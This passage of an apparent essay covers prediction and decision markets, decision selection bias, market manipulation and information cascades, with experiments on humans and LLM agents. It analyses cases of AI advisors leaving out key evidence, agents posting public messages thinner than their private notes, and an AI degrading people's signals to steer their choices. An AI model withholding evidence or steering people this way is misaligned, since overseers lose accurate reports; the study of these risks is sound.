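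The payment case has the same structure as the coin game, because the missing guard and the slow server matter mainly in combination. If the AI and the engineer could both bet repeatedly on whether customers will pay twice, each might profit by letting the other bet first. Rewarding the AI for how much it improves the human's forecast could create the same problem if the two took several turns.

Overlapping knowledge has the opposite effect. In another variant by Chen and colleagues, there is a 50% chance that Bob has seen the same coin as Alice, and otherwise he has seen nothing. Alice should then report honestly at once, because Bob may profit from the same fact first. Believing that others already knew made employees in the open-secrets research less willing to speak up. In a scoring-rule market, the same belief is a reason to speak sooner, because the market pays only for new information.

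Bluffing does not always distort the forecast permanently. In *Gaming prediction markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) study a market with no last round, where traders value early profits more than late ones. In every equilibrium, the price converges to the level that would reflect everyone's information. This is little help to someone who must decide before the price converges. In *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, Ghoneim and Williamson (2012) propose payment rules that keep traders honest without restrictive conditions on how they influence each other's beliefs. These rules increase the sponsor's worst-case loss, but they show that their markets keep the increase to the minimum.

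### Evidence from experiments

Even honest bets can leave out what a plain report would include. Suppose two people each see a different fair coin after it is flipped, and they can bet on whether exactly one coin shows heads in a market that opens at 50%. Each person still believes 50% after seeing their own coin, so neither has a reason to trade and the price never moves, even though they could settle the question by each reporting what they saw.

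*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) uses only bets on which the price can't get stuck in this way. In theory, rational traders then bring all their information into the price, whether or not they plan ahead. Galanis had teams of three AI agents, built on eight language models, trade in 1,772 markets under the logarithmic rule. Each agent had private signals, and the team's combined signals revealed the right answer to a yes-or-no question.

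The median market gave almost 100% to the right answer at the two easiest levels, 73% at the hard level and 50% at the hardest, which is no better than a coin toss. In the hardest markets, agents had to reason through several layers of what others must know to interpret their bets. In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better at every level except the hardest, where they tended to hedge near 50% instead of being confidently wrong. A payment rule that rewards honesty is therefore not enough if traders can't work out what each other's bets mean.

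Galanis also let some agents post public messages, which didn't improve accuracy. In 99% of markets, the agents' public messages were on average much shorter than their private notes and differed from them in content. Galanis calls this hoarding, although a short message can still contain the one fact that matters. An AI also judged how much each message revealed about the agent's signal, which is a better measure of withholding. Agents revealed little at first and more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in markets they knew would last nine rounds, where revealing more in round 3 made no strategic sense. Instructions to maximise long-run profit didn't affect accuracy either. The results don't show deference, because the agents were competing for money and none of the treatments varied whether an agent believed another knew more.

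Human traders also leave much of what they know out of the price. Galanis cites a 2021 analysis by Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth, which covered 664 experimental markets from five studies. Prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of traders' private information. The shortfall could reflect traders strategically holding back what they knew, but it could also reflect caution about risk or a failure to learn from prices.

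Dianat and Siemroth (2021), in *Improving decisions with market information*, added a manager who had to use the market price to make a decision. In their laboratory experiment, the best choice depended on the state of a project. Workers had information about that state and could reveal it by trading in a company prediction market. Dianat and Siemroth compared two market designs, one of which should in theory have given the manager more information, and varied whether participants received advice on how the market was supposed to work.

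Without the advice, managers made worse decisions under the theoretically better design. With it, their decisions improved and were about equally good under both designs, although prices were more accurate under the theoretically better one. So the payment rule's effect on what people revealed depended on how well they understood it, and more accurate prices didn't lead to noticeably better decisions.

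The experiment tests whether a market can carry information from advisors to a human decider, and it gives a reason to explain the payment rule to everyone involved. It provides much less evidence about strategic reticence, because the workers had the information the manager needed. A worker who held back was therefore not deferring to a manager who knew more.

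## What does a forecast tell a decider who has private information?

A market on whether a product will launch on time forecasts one event, but someone choosing between options needs a forecast for each. Robin Hanson posted a proposal on 25 April 1996 for getting these forecasts from traders, as he recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026) on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In a *decision market*, people bet on how each option will turn out, the decider uses the prices to choose one, and the organiser refunds every bet on the others. For example, a board could run one market on the company's share price if it dismisses the chief executive and another on the share price if it doesn't.

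Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate. In July 2026, market prices implied that he was lowering the party's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points compared with an unknown replacement. That estimate compares the party's chances if he drops out with its chances if he stays. But if a candidate would drop out only when private polls looked hopeless, the party's chances after a withdrawal would look poor because of those polls, even if withdrawing helped.

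The question "How will this turn out if you choose it?" differs from "How would it turn out if you chose it regardless of what you know?" Statisticians write the answers as P(outcome | choice) and P(outcome | do(choice)). The difference between these probabilities is *decision selection bias*, which arises when the decider uses information that the forecasters lack.

### An honest forecast can hide the advisor's view

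Suppose a project is worth +10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad. The decider has a private signal that is right 80% of the time, and she adopts the project only if the signal is favourable. An advisor has separate evidence and thinks the project is good with probability p.

If the decider chose by tossing a coin, the advisor would expect an adopted project to be worth 20p − 10. But she adopts only after a favourable signal, so the chance that an adopted project is good is

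0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)).

An advisor who thinks the project is 30% likely to be good expects −4 if adoption is random. If the decider, who has private information, chooses to adopt the project, the same advisor's honest forecast is +2.6. The table gives the forecasts for other beliefs and for better-informed deciders.

| Advisor's belief that the project is good | Adopted by coin toss | Decider right 80% | Decider right 95% | Decider right 99% | Decider always right |
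| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −8 | −3.8 | +3.6 | +8.3 | +10 |
| 30% | −4 | +2.6 | +7.8 | +9.5 | +10 |
| 50% | 0 | +6.0 | +9.0 | +9.8 | +10 |
| 70% | +4 | +8.1 | +9.6 | +9.9 | +10 |
| 90% | +8 | +9.5 | +9.9 | +10.0 | +10 |

The more the decider knows, the less the forecast reveals about what the advisor knows. If she is always right, every advisor forecasts +10, which does no harm because she doesn't need the advice. A decider who is right 80% of the time does need it in some cases, but an advisor who doubts the project may still give her a positive number. That number correctly answers the question, but she can't tell from it that the advisor has doubts.

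### When the decider can work back

A decider who understands how the advisor reached the forecast can work backwards to the advisor's original estimate. A favourable signal that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds that the project is good by four. A forecast of +2.6 implies a 63% chance that the project is good, or odds of 12 to 7. Dividing by four gives odds of 3 to 7, or the original 30%.

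If she doesn't do this, she can go wrong whichever signal she has. With an unfavourable signal, she may see a forecast of +2.6 and adopt a project that is worth −8.1 on average. With a favourable signal, she may count that signal twice. An advisor who puts the project at 10% and forecasts −3.8 has already assumed that the decider's signal is favourable. If she treats this forecast as independent of her signal and adds the signal again, she gets +2.8 and adopts when she should refuse.

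To work back from the forecast to the advisor's own estimate, the decider also needs to know how accurate the advisor thinks she is. Suppose the advisor puts the project at 10% likely to be good but believes that she is right 99% of the time. It forecasts +8.3. She knows that she is right only 80% of the time, so she divides the odds implied by the forecast by four and concludes that the advisor thinks the project is 73% likely to be good. If her signal is favourable, she adopts a project that loses 3.8 on average. She would have refused it if the advisor had told her "10%". The advisor answered honestly, but because it overestimated her accuracy, the result is at least as bad as if it had stayed silent.

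Even a correct assumption about the decider's accuracy helps little if the forecast is too coarse. If the decider really is right 99% of the time, a forecast rounded to +10 could come from an advisor with any belief above 28%. The calculation also assumes that the advisor and the decider make independent errors, which is doubtful if they have read the same documents.

### Hanson's remedies

Hanson listed decision selection bias among the problems of decision markets in *Conditional Markets*, an early set of slides. *Decision Selection Bias*, his later post on Overcoming Bias, illustrates it with a board that knows more than the traders about what will happen if it fires the chief executive. A version with just two equally likely situations shows the effect.

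| | Share price if dismissed | Share price if kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Situation 1 | $100 | $60 |
| Situation 2 | $110 | $120 |

The board knows which situation it is in, but the traders don't. Given what the traders know, dismissal is better, because it is worth $105 on average and keeping the chief executive is worth $90. But the board will dismiss the chief executive only in situation 1 and will otherwise keep them. Honest traders therefore price dismissal at its value in situation 1, $100, and keeping at its value in situation 2, $120. Anyone who read those prices as advice would keep the chief executive.

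Hanson designed his example as a worst case and argues, from plots of other cases, that such reversals are rare. Their frequency must depend on the kind of decision. In the project example, for every belief between 20% and 50%, the forecast is positive while the advisor's own estimate is negative.

His main remedy is to get the decider's information into the price, by publishing it or by letting people who have it trade. An advisor who puts the project at 30% and then learns the decider's signal will forecast +2.6 if the signal is favourable and −8.1 if it isn't, and either forecast is then the right guide to the decision. He also wants the organiser to announce the moment of decision, so that traders needn't worry that the decider will learn something after they bet.

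Hanson's third suggestion is to reject at random about 5% of the changes the market would otherwise have accepted, which does less harm than adopting changes at random. He expects this to give good estimates for rejection but concedes that the estimates for adoption may stay biased. A commenter on the post suggests that the bets would have to be conditional on the decision having been random, which seems right. Random rejections don't change the mix of projects that the decider adopts, so the forecast given adoption stays at +2.6. They barely change the mix of rejected projects either, because with an advisor at 30%, only about 3% of rejections would be random.

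A scheme that Hanson described in 2006 meets the reader's condition. The decider rolls two dice and, if both show a one, tosses a coin to make the decision. Traders forecast only what will happen in that case, so the advisors at 30% and 70% go back to forecasting −4 and +4. If half of all projects are good, the decider earns an average of 3 per project by following her signal and nothing by tossing a coin, so the scheme reduces her average earnings by about 0.08 per project. That loss is small, but nobody overseeing a dangerous system could approve a change by tossing a coin.

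### The coin that traders overpay for

The blogger Dynomight objects that conditional prices can mislead even when market prices determine the choice. In Dynomight's example, coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is rigged to land on the same side every time, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. People bet on both coins, and the organiser flips whichever has the higher price. The organiser pays $1 for each bet on that coin if it lands heads, and refunds bets on the other coin.

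Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B if people may find out before the market closes whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and the trader will win. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get the money back.

Bolton Bailey ran this market on the forecasting site Manifold and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the price of B rose to about 90%. Rational traders would pay that much if they expected the market to pick the wrong coin about 14% of the time after the announcement. The article argues that real decisions rarely have such exact odds or a scheduled revelation. It also reports a second contest, in which Manifold's users used a decision market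 to choose their moves in rock-paper-scissors. They beat a single opponent 4–3, but random play would win such a series half the time.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices in the coin market are badly biased. He argues that this bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then arrives, and the decision then uses that information. In Bailey's market, this sequence caused no harm in the end because everyone knew what coin B was by the close.

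In Dynomight's harder version, the market may close on any day without warning, and the close and the revelation are equally likely to come first. Traders should then pay about 74 cents for coin B until the close. If the close comes first, the organiser flips B, and would do so even if coin A landed heads 70% of the time. Hanson proposes running a fresh market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option beside the two coins. A bet on "flip B now" is then worth 59 cents, because nothing can be revealed between the bet and the flip.

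This seems right, but only if the decider uses no information that the forecaster lacked. An engineer who reads an AI's forecast and then checks the code again before approving the change has put the three steps back in the harmful order.

### Can a market create the bias itself?

A critic of futarchy, Hanson's name for government by decision markets, argued in 2026 that traders can produce the bias even without an outside decider. For example, a proposed bronze bull might cost more than it brings in, lowering national welfare by 5 whether the economy is strong or weak. Without the statue, welfare would be 100 in a strong economy and 0 in a weak one, and the two are equally likely. If traders believe the statue will be approved 70% of the time in a strong economy and 30% of the time in a weak one, they will forecast welfare of 65 given approval and 30 given rejection. The market then approves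 the statue because traders treat approval as a sign of a strong economy.

Deciding 5% of cases by coin toss would hardly help. It would change the 70% and 30% to 69% and 31%, and the forecasts to 64 and 31.

The weak point is that the critic's model assumes the 70% and 30% link between approval and the economy instead of deriving it from trading. If closing prices alone determine the decision and every trader can see them, approval adds no information beyond the prices. The link can matter only if people bet before they know where prices will close. In that case, the late information is what other traders know, and events happen in the order Hanson warns about. The argument does show that putting the market in charge doesn't by itself remove the bias while informed people are still trading.

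### Advisors who steer the decision

The advisors so far have reported honestly, but cancelled bets can also reward lying, even when the decider has no private information. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) describes a manager who must hire developer A or B and wants a project finished on time. The market puts the chance of finishing on time at 60% with A and 80% with B. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%.

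B is the better choice, and the market's estimate of B's chance is already correct, so an honest expert earns nothing. But the expert can raise A to 70% and lower B to 69%. The manager then hires A, and the organiser cancels the bets on B, including the expert's false one. Under the logarithmic scoring rule with b = $100, the expert gains $2.16 on average from correcting A, and the manager's chance of finishing on time falls by 10 percentage points.

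Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. If the decider always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats the options alike makes honest forecasting the forecaster's best strategy, and neither does any rule published by then that treats them differently. Rewards can depend only on what happens after the choice, because nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out.

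Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, make the case for a partly random decision. Every option must have some chance of selection, and the organiser divides each payment by that chance. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, write the payment for changing a forecast as

(1/φ) × (score of the new forecast − score of the old one),

where φ is the probability with which the decider picked the option that she in fact chose. A bet on an unlikely option rarely counts but pays proportionately more when it does, so φ cancels out of the average. Forecasters who have one turn and care only about their average winnings then do best to be honest about every option.

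Suppose the manager hires the developer with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. Lowering B's forecast to 69% now costs the expert $3.07 on average, more than the $2.16 gained by correcting A's. If the expert leaves B's forecast unchanged, correcting A's still earns $2.16 on average, but it usually pays nothing, and if the manager hires A, it earns $308 or loses $575. The manager's chance of success falls by half a percentage point. Making the random choice less often would reduce that loss but make the expert's payments vary more.

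The same scaling can remove decision selection bias. If the decider in the project example adopts 95% of the time after a favourable signal and 5% of the time after an unfavourable one, the advisor at 30% still forecasts +1.8 under unscaled payments. If the organiser divides each payment by whichever of those percentages applied, the best forecast is −4. For this to work, the decider must disclose afterwards which signal she had.

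### Forecasting the decider's own signal

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, avoid random decisions by changing what advisors forecast. The decider keeps her signal secret and asks each advisor how likely it is to be favourable. She scores the answers against the signal itself, so the advisors' pay doesn't depend on what she decides. She then combines their forecasts with her signal and picks the best option every time.

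In the project example, the advisor's answer would be 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is the advisor's belief. An advisor who believes 30% would answer 38%, and one who believes 70% would answer 62%. The decider can recover either belief by subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.6. If the decider's signal were perfect, the answers would be 30% and 70%. The advisor's belief therefore becomes easier to see as the decider's knowledge improves, whereas in a forecast given adoption it becomes harder to see.

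Wang and Pfeiffer tested the method in a simulation with three learning agents and two options, where each signal was right two thirds of the time. After about five million rounds, the decider chose as well as a statistical model that had all the signals. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) had earlier used decision-market scoring to train simulated agents with scattered information, but its decider had no signal of her own. Such a decider can still use the proxy method by giving one advisor a share of her profit in return for its signal and asking the other advisors to forecast that signal.

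The method elicits only the part of an advisor's evidence that helps predict the decider's signal. In the payment case, the missing guard does not help predict the slow server, so if the AI had been asked only to predict what the engineer had noticed, the record would have omitted the missing guard.

### Tests with people

Teschner and colleagues tested steering with workers recruited online. Two urns each held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black, and an automated decider's goal was to draw a black ball. Each participant learned the exact contents of both urns and could trade in a market on each. In about half the rounds, misleading the decider paid more than honesty, on average five times as much.

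In the first experiment, 398 people traded alone.

| How the decider chose an urn | Worse urn had the higher price | Decider chose the worse urn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drew from both | 17.4% | – |
| At random | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Usually the higher price | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always the higher price | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Participants steered the decision when they could profit from it, but the effect was small. The random element didn't make participants more honest in setting prices, and it led to many more bad choices. However, the experimenters' rule was very random. With the same prices, a decider who ignored them only 5% of the time would have chosen the worse urn in about 24% of rounds.

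The second experiment put 186 people in pairs, and the steering disappeared. Prices were no less accurate when they determined the choice than when the choice was random. A trader who pushes a price down risks having the other trader correct it at the last moment.

Forsell (2016), in *Experimental testing of old and new hypotheses in economics*, compared three combinations of payment and decision rules in hypothetical markets. The decision markets forecast less accurately than ordinary prediction markets, probably because they were more complicated, and the choice of rules made little difference. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that managers who suspected manipulation made too little use of market prices and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

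The decider in Teschner and colleagues' study had no information that the traders lacked, so the results bear on steering and not on decision selection bias. The closest thing to a test of that bias is Bailey's coin market, where it was large.

### How to put the question to an AI advisor

An engineer who asks an AI reviewer "Will this be all right if I approve it?" is asking for a forecast conditional on her approval. An AI that believes she reviews carefully can honestly answer "probably" while knowing that the guard against double charging is missing. She would do better to ask, "If this change went live without further review, how likely is it that customers would be charged twice, and what evidence have you seen?"

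The second half of that question matters as much as the first, because a probability alone wouldn't have told her about the missing guard, which she needs to know about to see why the slow server is dangerous. If she already has a forecast conditional on her approval, she can ask what the AI assumed she had checked, and adjust the forecast if it assumed wrong. When the AI decides and a person advises it, the AI should ask its questions in the same way.

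None of these experiments tried the two wordings on a language model, so we don't know how much rewording the question would help. It may not be enough for an AI that learned to forecast from records of past changes. Those records show what happened to changes that somebody approved, so the AI may give the forecast for an approved change whatever the question says. Asking for the evidence as well as the number gives some protection against this.

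Sometimes the forecast given approval is the right one to ask for. A finance team that has to set aside money for refunds should want to know how approved changes turn out, because only those changes will reach customers.

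## What is lost when people see others' choices before giving their own?

A numerical forecast gives the decider some idea of how strong the forecaster's evidence is. Many deciders see much less. A code review page, for example, may show that two colleagues have approved a change but not what either of them checked. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch worked out that when people choose in turn and see only the choices before theirs, everyone may sensibly start copying after as few as two choices. From then on, nobody's own evidence has any effect. Economists call this an *information cascade*.

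### Why the third reviewer ignores her own test

Suppose several reviewers look at a code change one after another. The change is as likely to be faulty as sound, and approving a faulty change is as bad as rejecting a sound one. Each reviewer runs a test that gives the right answer two thirds of the time, independently of the other tests, and then approves or rejects the change. Later reviewers see the earlier decisions but not the test results.

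The first reviewer knows only her own test result, so her click reveals it. If the second reviewer's result agrees with that click, she clicks the same button. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out, and we can assume she follows her own. Her click therefore reveals her result too.

Now suppose both have approved, but the third reviewer's test says the change is faulty. The chance of getting these three results is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27 if the change is sound and 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27 if it is faulty. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is sound is

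(4/27) / (4/27 + 2/27) = 2/3.

The third reviewer should approve even though the change failed her test. She would also have approved, with more confidence, if it had passed. The fourth reviewer therefore learns nothing from her approval and has only the first two approvals and her own test to go on. She approves too, and so does everyone after her. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) explains that in this kind of model, copying begins when one answer leads by two and then never stops.

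Nobody here means to conceal anything. The third reviewer would gladly mention her failed test, but the page has only two buttons. She is right that the others together know more than she does, and approving is her best choice. But the people after her don't learn her result, which they could have used. She could have shared it if the page had allowed a one-line comment, or if all the reviewers had recorded their results before seeing anyone's choice.

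### How often everyone settles on the wrong answer

If p is the accuracy of each test, the first two tests are both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)². Otherwise they disagree, the clicks cancel out, and the next two reviewers start afresh. A long line of reviewers therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability

(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

For p = 2/3 this is (1/9) / (5/9), or 20%. That figure assumes people follow their own signal at a tie, which is the rule *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025) adopts. The paper notes that Bikhchandani and colleagues had people toss a coin instead. With the coin, the second click is a less reliable guide to the second test, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises to 29%.

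The table compares a long line of reviewers with a decider who sees 51 test results and goes with the majority.

| Accuracy of each test | Long line settles on the wrong answer | Majority of 51 results is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 40% | 24% |
| 60% | 31% | 7% |
| 67% | 20% | under 1% |
| 80% | 6% | under 1% |

Copying still beats working alone, since a single reviewer with a test that is 67% accurate is wrong a third of the time. But the improvement soon stops, because on average only 3.6 reviewers reveal a test result, however many take part. With an unlimited number of reviewers, a decider who sees only their choices would be right 80% of the time. That is little better than the 79% from seeing five test results directly, and seeing seven would give 83%.

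### When the best-informed party goes first

Arghal, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering the Herd*, give the rule for signals of unequal quality. Let b be the chance that the change is sound, judging only by the earlier choices, and let q be the accuracy of the next person's signal. That person acts on her own signal only if

1 − q ≤ b ≤ q.

Outside this range she makes the same choice whatever her signal, so b stays where it was.

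A single choice can therefore start a cascade if whoever chooses first knows more than those who follow. Suppose an AI that is right 80% of the time posts its verdict, and five engineers who are each right 70% of the time then vote in turn. Each should vote with the AI. All six verdicts then match, but they are right only 80% of the time, the same as the AI alone. If the engineers had reported their own findings instead, the decision could have been right 88.1% of the time, as with the 80% decider and five advisors in the first worked example. The arithmetic is the same if a senior engineer goes first and five AI reviewers follow, provided the reviewers' errors are independent.

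By the same rule, cascades are fragile. After two approvals based on 67% tests, b is 80%, and it stays there even if fifty more people approve. A newcomer with a 90% test should therefore follow her own result, and if her test fails, her rejection will outweigh all the approvals. If someone publicly posted even one failed 67% test, b would fall to 67%, and the next reviewer's own test would count again.

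Arghal and colleagues use the model to study an AI that supplies each person's signal and incurs a penalty for changing its accuracy. If the AI's only goal is for people to choose correctly, making signals less accurate never helps it. If its goal is to get people to choose a particular answer, less accurate signals sometimes help, even if it lies to no one, because people who already lean toward that answer will copy each other once their own evidence is too weak to change their minds.

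### Do people copy too much?

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the model on 72 students in groups of six. In each round the experimenters secretly chose one of two urns. Each urn held three balls, two of them marked with that urn's letter, so a single draw pointed to the right urn two thirds of the time. The students took turns drawing a ball privately and announcing which urn they thought it came from, and they earned money if they were right. In 56 rounds the earlier choices favoured one urn strongly enough to start a cascade, and cascades formed in 41 of them.

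Later experiments suggest that people copy less than the theory predicts. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran their own cascade experiment to test whether cascades form through Bayesian reasoning. They found little sign of it, and the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 such experiments. Most participants kept to their own signal even when the data showed they would do better to follow others. The average participant gave up her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2:1, although she should have done so at any odds above 1:1. The third reviewer in the example faces odds of exactly 2:1, so real people in her place would copy only about half the time. When copying was best, participants earned 53% of what they could have, barely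 more than if they had chosen at random.

This probably overstates the problem. Weizsäcker used the experimental draws to estimate how accurate the signals were, although the experimenters had set the true accuracy and told participants what it was. *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012) redid the analysis with the true values on 30,683 decisions, in a dataset that overlaps about 95% with Weizsäcker's.

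| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often people copied when copying was best | 44% | 60% |
| Chance of being wrong at which half of people gave up their own signal | 68% | 61% |

In the new analysis, participants weren't bad at learning from others. They earned 87% of the possible amount when copying was best and 93% when following their own signal was best. They still leaned towards their own signals, since they made the right choice 92% of the time when that meant following them.

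This stubbornness makes the individual less accurate but helps the group. Suppose half of the reviewers whose test contradicts two approvals go with the test. If the third reviewer rejects the change, everyone can tell that her test failed. The odds that the change is sound then fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and the fourth reviewer's test matters again. If the third reviewer approves, the odds rise only to 5:1, because she might have approved despite a failed test. Since each choice still carries some evidence, later reviewers can correct a wrong cascade. But a reviewer who follows her test against two approvals is right only one time in three, while copying would have made her right two times in three.

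People can also rely too much on others' choices, depending on who has seen what. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that compared people who chose one at a time with people who chose four at a time. When four people chose at a time, learning from others did harm on average, and participants would have done much better to ignore everyone else. The problem is double counting, because four people who choose together have all seen the same earlier choices, and each of their answers already reflects that evidence. Someone who treats the four answers as independent counts the earlier evidence four times. To correct for this, she has to give the earlier choices negative weight, which few people would think to do. A human overseer has the same problem when four AI reviewers have all read the same first comment.

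### Songs chosen by 168,480 AI agents

Language models now often work in groups where each agent sees what earlier ones chose. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this leads to herding. The study adapts the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs from separate online "worlds". In some worlds, people could see how many times others had downloaded each song.

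Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs and ran 12,960 agents on each of 13 models, 168,480 in all. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and favourite genres. It picked four songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one world of 1,440 agents did not see others' choices. In eight worlds with weak influence, agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far. In another eight with strong influence, the songs were also listed in order of popularity.

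The researchers measured how far each world's recommendations diverged from those of the independent world. The models' average divergence was about nine times that of the Music Lab's human participants under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. These ratios exaggerate the contrast because the measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows with the square of the shift for small changes, so nine times the divergence is closer to three times the shift in each song's share. The researchers also measured how much a song's share varied between parallel worlds, which avoids this exaggeration. By that measure, models that don't reason before answering were more than twice as unpredictable as people, and reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable than people.

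Early choices had a lasting effect. Under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent world did, for all 13 models. With human participants in the Music Lab, song rankings tended to move back toward the independent ranking, and were closer to it in the second half than in the first in 15 of the 16 influence worlds. Among the models, some worlds moved closer and others further away, with an average change near zero under strong influence. Hashemi and colleagues note that the rankings might still have moved closer in longer runs.

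More capable models herded less. The correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weaker correlation could be due to chance. Under strong influence, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as far as GPT-5. Newer models have come out since this test, and they may well herd less on a task like this.

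The comparison with people is loose. People listened to real songs and downloaded them, whereas the agents read lyrics and made recommendations, and Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched human experiment could show whether these differences matter. Taste also has no right answer, so a world's divergence from independent judgement isn't a mistake in the way that approving a faulty change is. The agents had no private facts about the songs. Popularity affected recommendations partly by drawing attention to certain songs, since an agent could recommend only songs it had chosen to read. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read twelve songs instead of four, herding decreased but didn't disappear.

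*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of their contacts have shared it. Agents almost never shared a post when 2 of their 10 contacts had shared it, but did so far more often when 20 of 100 had. This difference would be sensible if the twenty had judged independently, but in a cascade most of them may only have copied the first two.

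A position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), reports the opposite trend as models get larger. When AI agents assessed applications one after another, models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. The paper's interpretation is that the first agent's decision passed unchanged from agent to agent. Agreement alone is weak evidence of that, because copies of a model that read the same application would often agree without seeing each other's answers. The near absence of corrections is more worrying. These results may not conflict with those of Hashemi and colleagues, who ranked models by ability instead of size and gave them a task with no errors to correct.

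In the same work, soft wording sometimes made later agents harsher than intended. When an earlier agent described a risk as "slightly elevated but acceptable", later agents often took this as a sign of hidden problems. They turned down 23% more applications than when the same data came with neutral wording.

### AI agents with private signals

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested whether models give up their own evidence when they see others' choices. It used nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a design based on Anderson and Holt's. In the medical version, the model was a clinician choosing between two equally likely diagnoses. It saw a symptom that pointed to the right one 66.7% of the time, and then the diagnoses of one to three colleagues, each also right 66.7% of the time. The signals were right 55% of the time in a legal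 version and 70% in an investment version.

The models mostly chose well. In the medical task, when the evidence favoured one answer by 2:1, as it does for the third reviewer, they chose that answer 94% of the time. The researchers also estimated how much weight each piece of evidence had in the models' stated confidence, where 1 is the correct weight.

| Task | Accuracy of each signal | Weight on own signal | Weight on each colleague's choice | Followed own signal at a tie |
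| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

The models leaned towards their colleagues most when all the evidence was weak. The paper compares this to people conforming for approval when they are unsure, but the effect is smaller than it looks. A weight of 1.55 means treating a colleague who is right 55% of the time as if they were right 58% of the time. Each level of accuracy also appeared in only one task, so the legal wording may have caused the difference. The models gave the same weight to human and AI colleagues, which doesn't suggest that they deferred to humans as such. (Yielding to a user who states an opinion is a different situation.)

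The prompt in this study supplied the colleagues' choices and described the colleagues as equally reliable, so the models were right to count a third matching diagnosis as new evidence. In a real cascade, a third match would add no evidence, and this experiment can't show whether the models would notice that.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had AI models make the choices themselves, in a repeat of a 2009 trading experiment whose participants were 32 finance professionals in London. An asset was worth either 0 or 100, and eight traders acted in turn. Each trader could see the earlier trades and had a private signal that was right 70% of the time. The AI traders ran on four models that are now old: Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

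In one version the price stayed at 50, which makes the game equivalent to the cascade model. Once buyers outnumbered sellers by two, or the reverse, a trader should have copied the majority. This applied to about a third of decisions, but the AI traders followed their own signals more than 99% of the time. In another version the price moved slowly. The AI traders then followed their own signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals, and again missed many cases in which copying would have been more profitable.

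The traders' written explanations suggest why. In almost two thirds of them, the trader had worked out the asset's value from its own signal alone, ignoring the earlier trades. When Hansen and Lee told the models at each turn whether copying was optimal, the models correctly copied in 44% of all decisions in the fixed-price version, out of a possible 51%. They also copied in some cases where they shouldn't have.

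Language models copied each other's song choices but ignored each other's trades. The most likely reason is that the tasks differed in how much the models had to infer. In the medical task, the prompt stated how reliable each colleague was, and the models used that information fairly well. In the trading game, they had to infer that a purchase probably meant a favourable signal, and they usually didn't. The song agents had no signal of their own to weigh against the recommendation counts. None of these experiments varied whether a model believed that a particular person knew more, so they measure how models use others' choices, not whether models withhold information out of deference.

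Hansen and Lee treat the missed chances to copy as errors, which they were for the individual traders. But these missed chances help someone who watches all eight trades at the fixed price and then has to decide what the asset is worth. If every trader follows their own signal, that person can recover all eight signals and be right 87% of the time, compared with 83% if the traders copy whenever it benefits them.

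## Do group members say what only they know?

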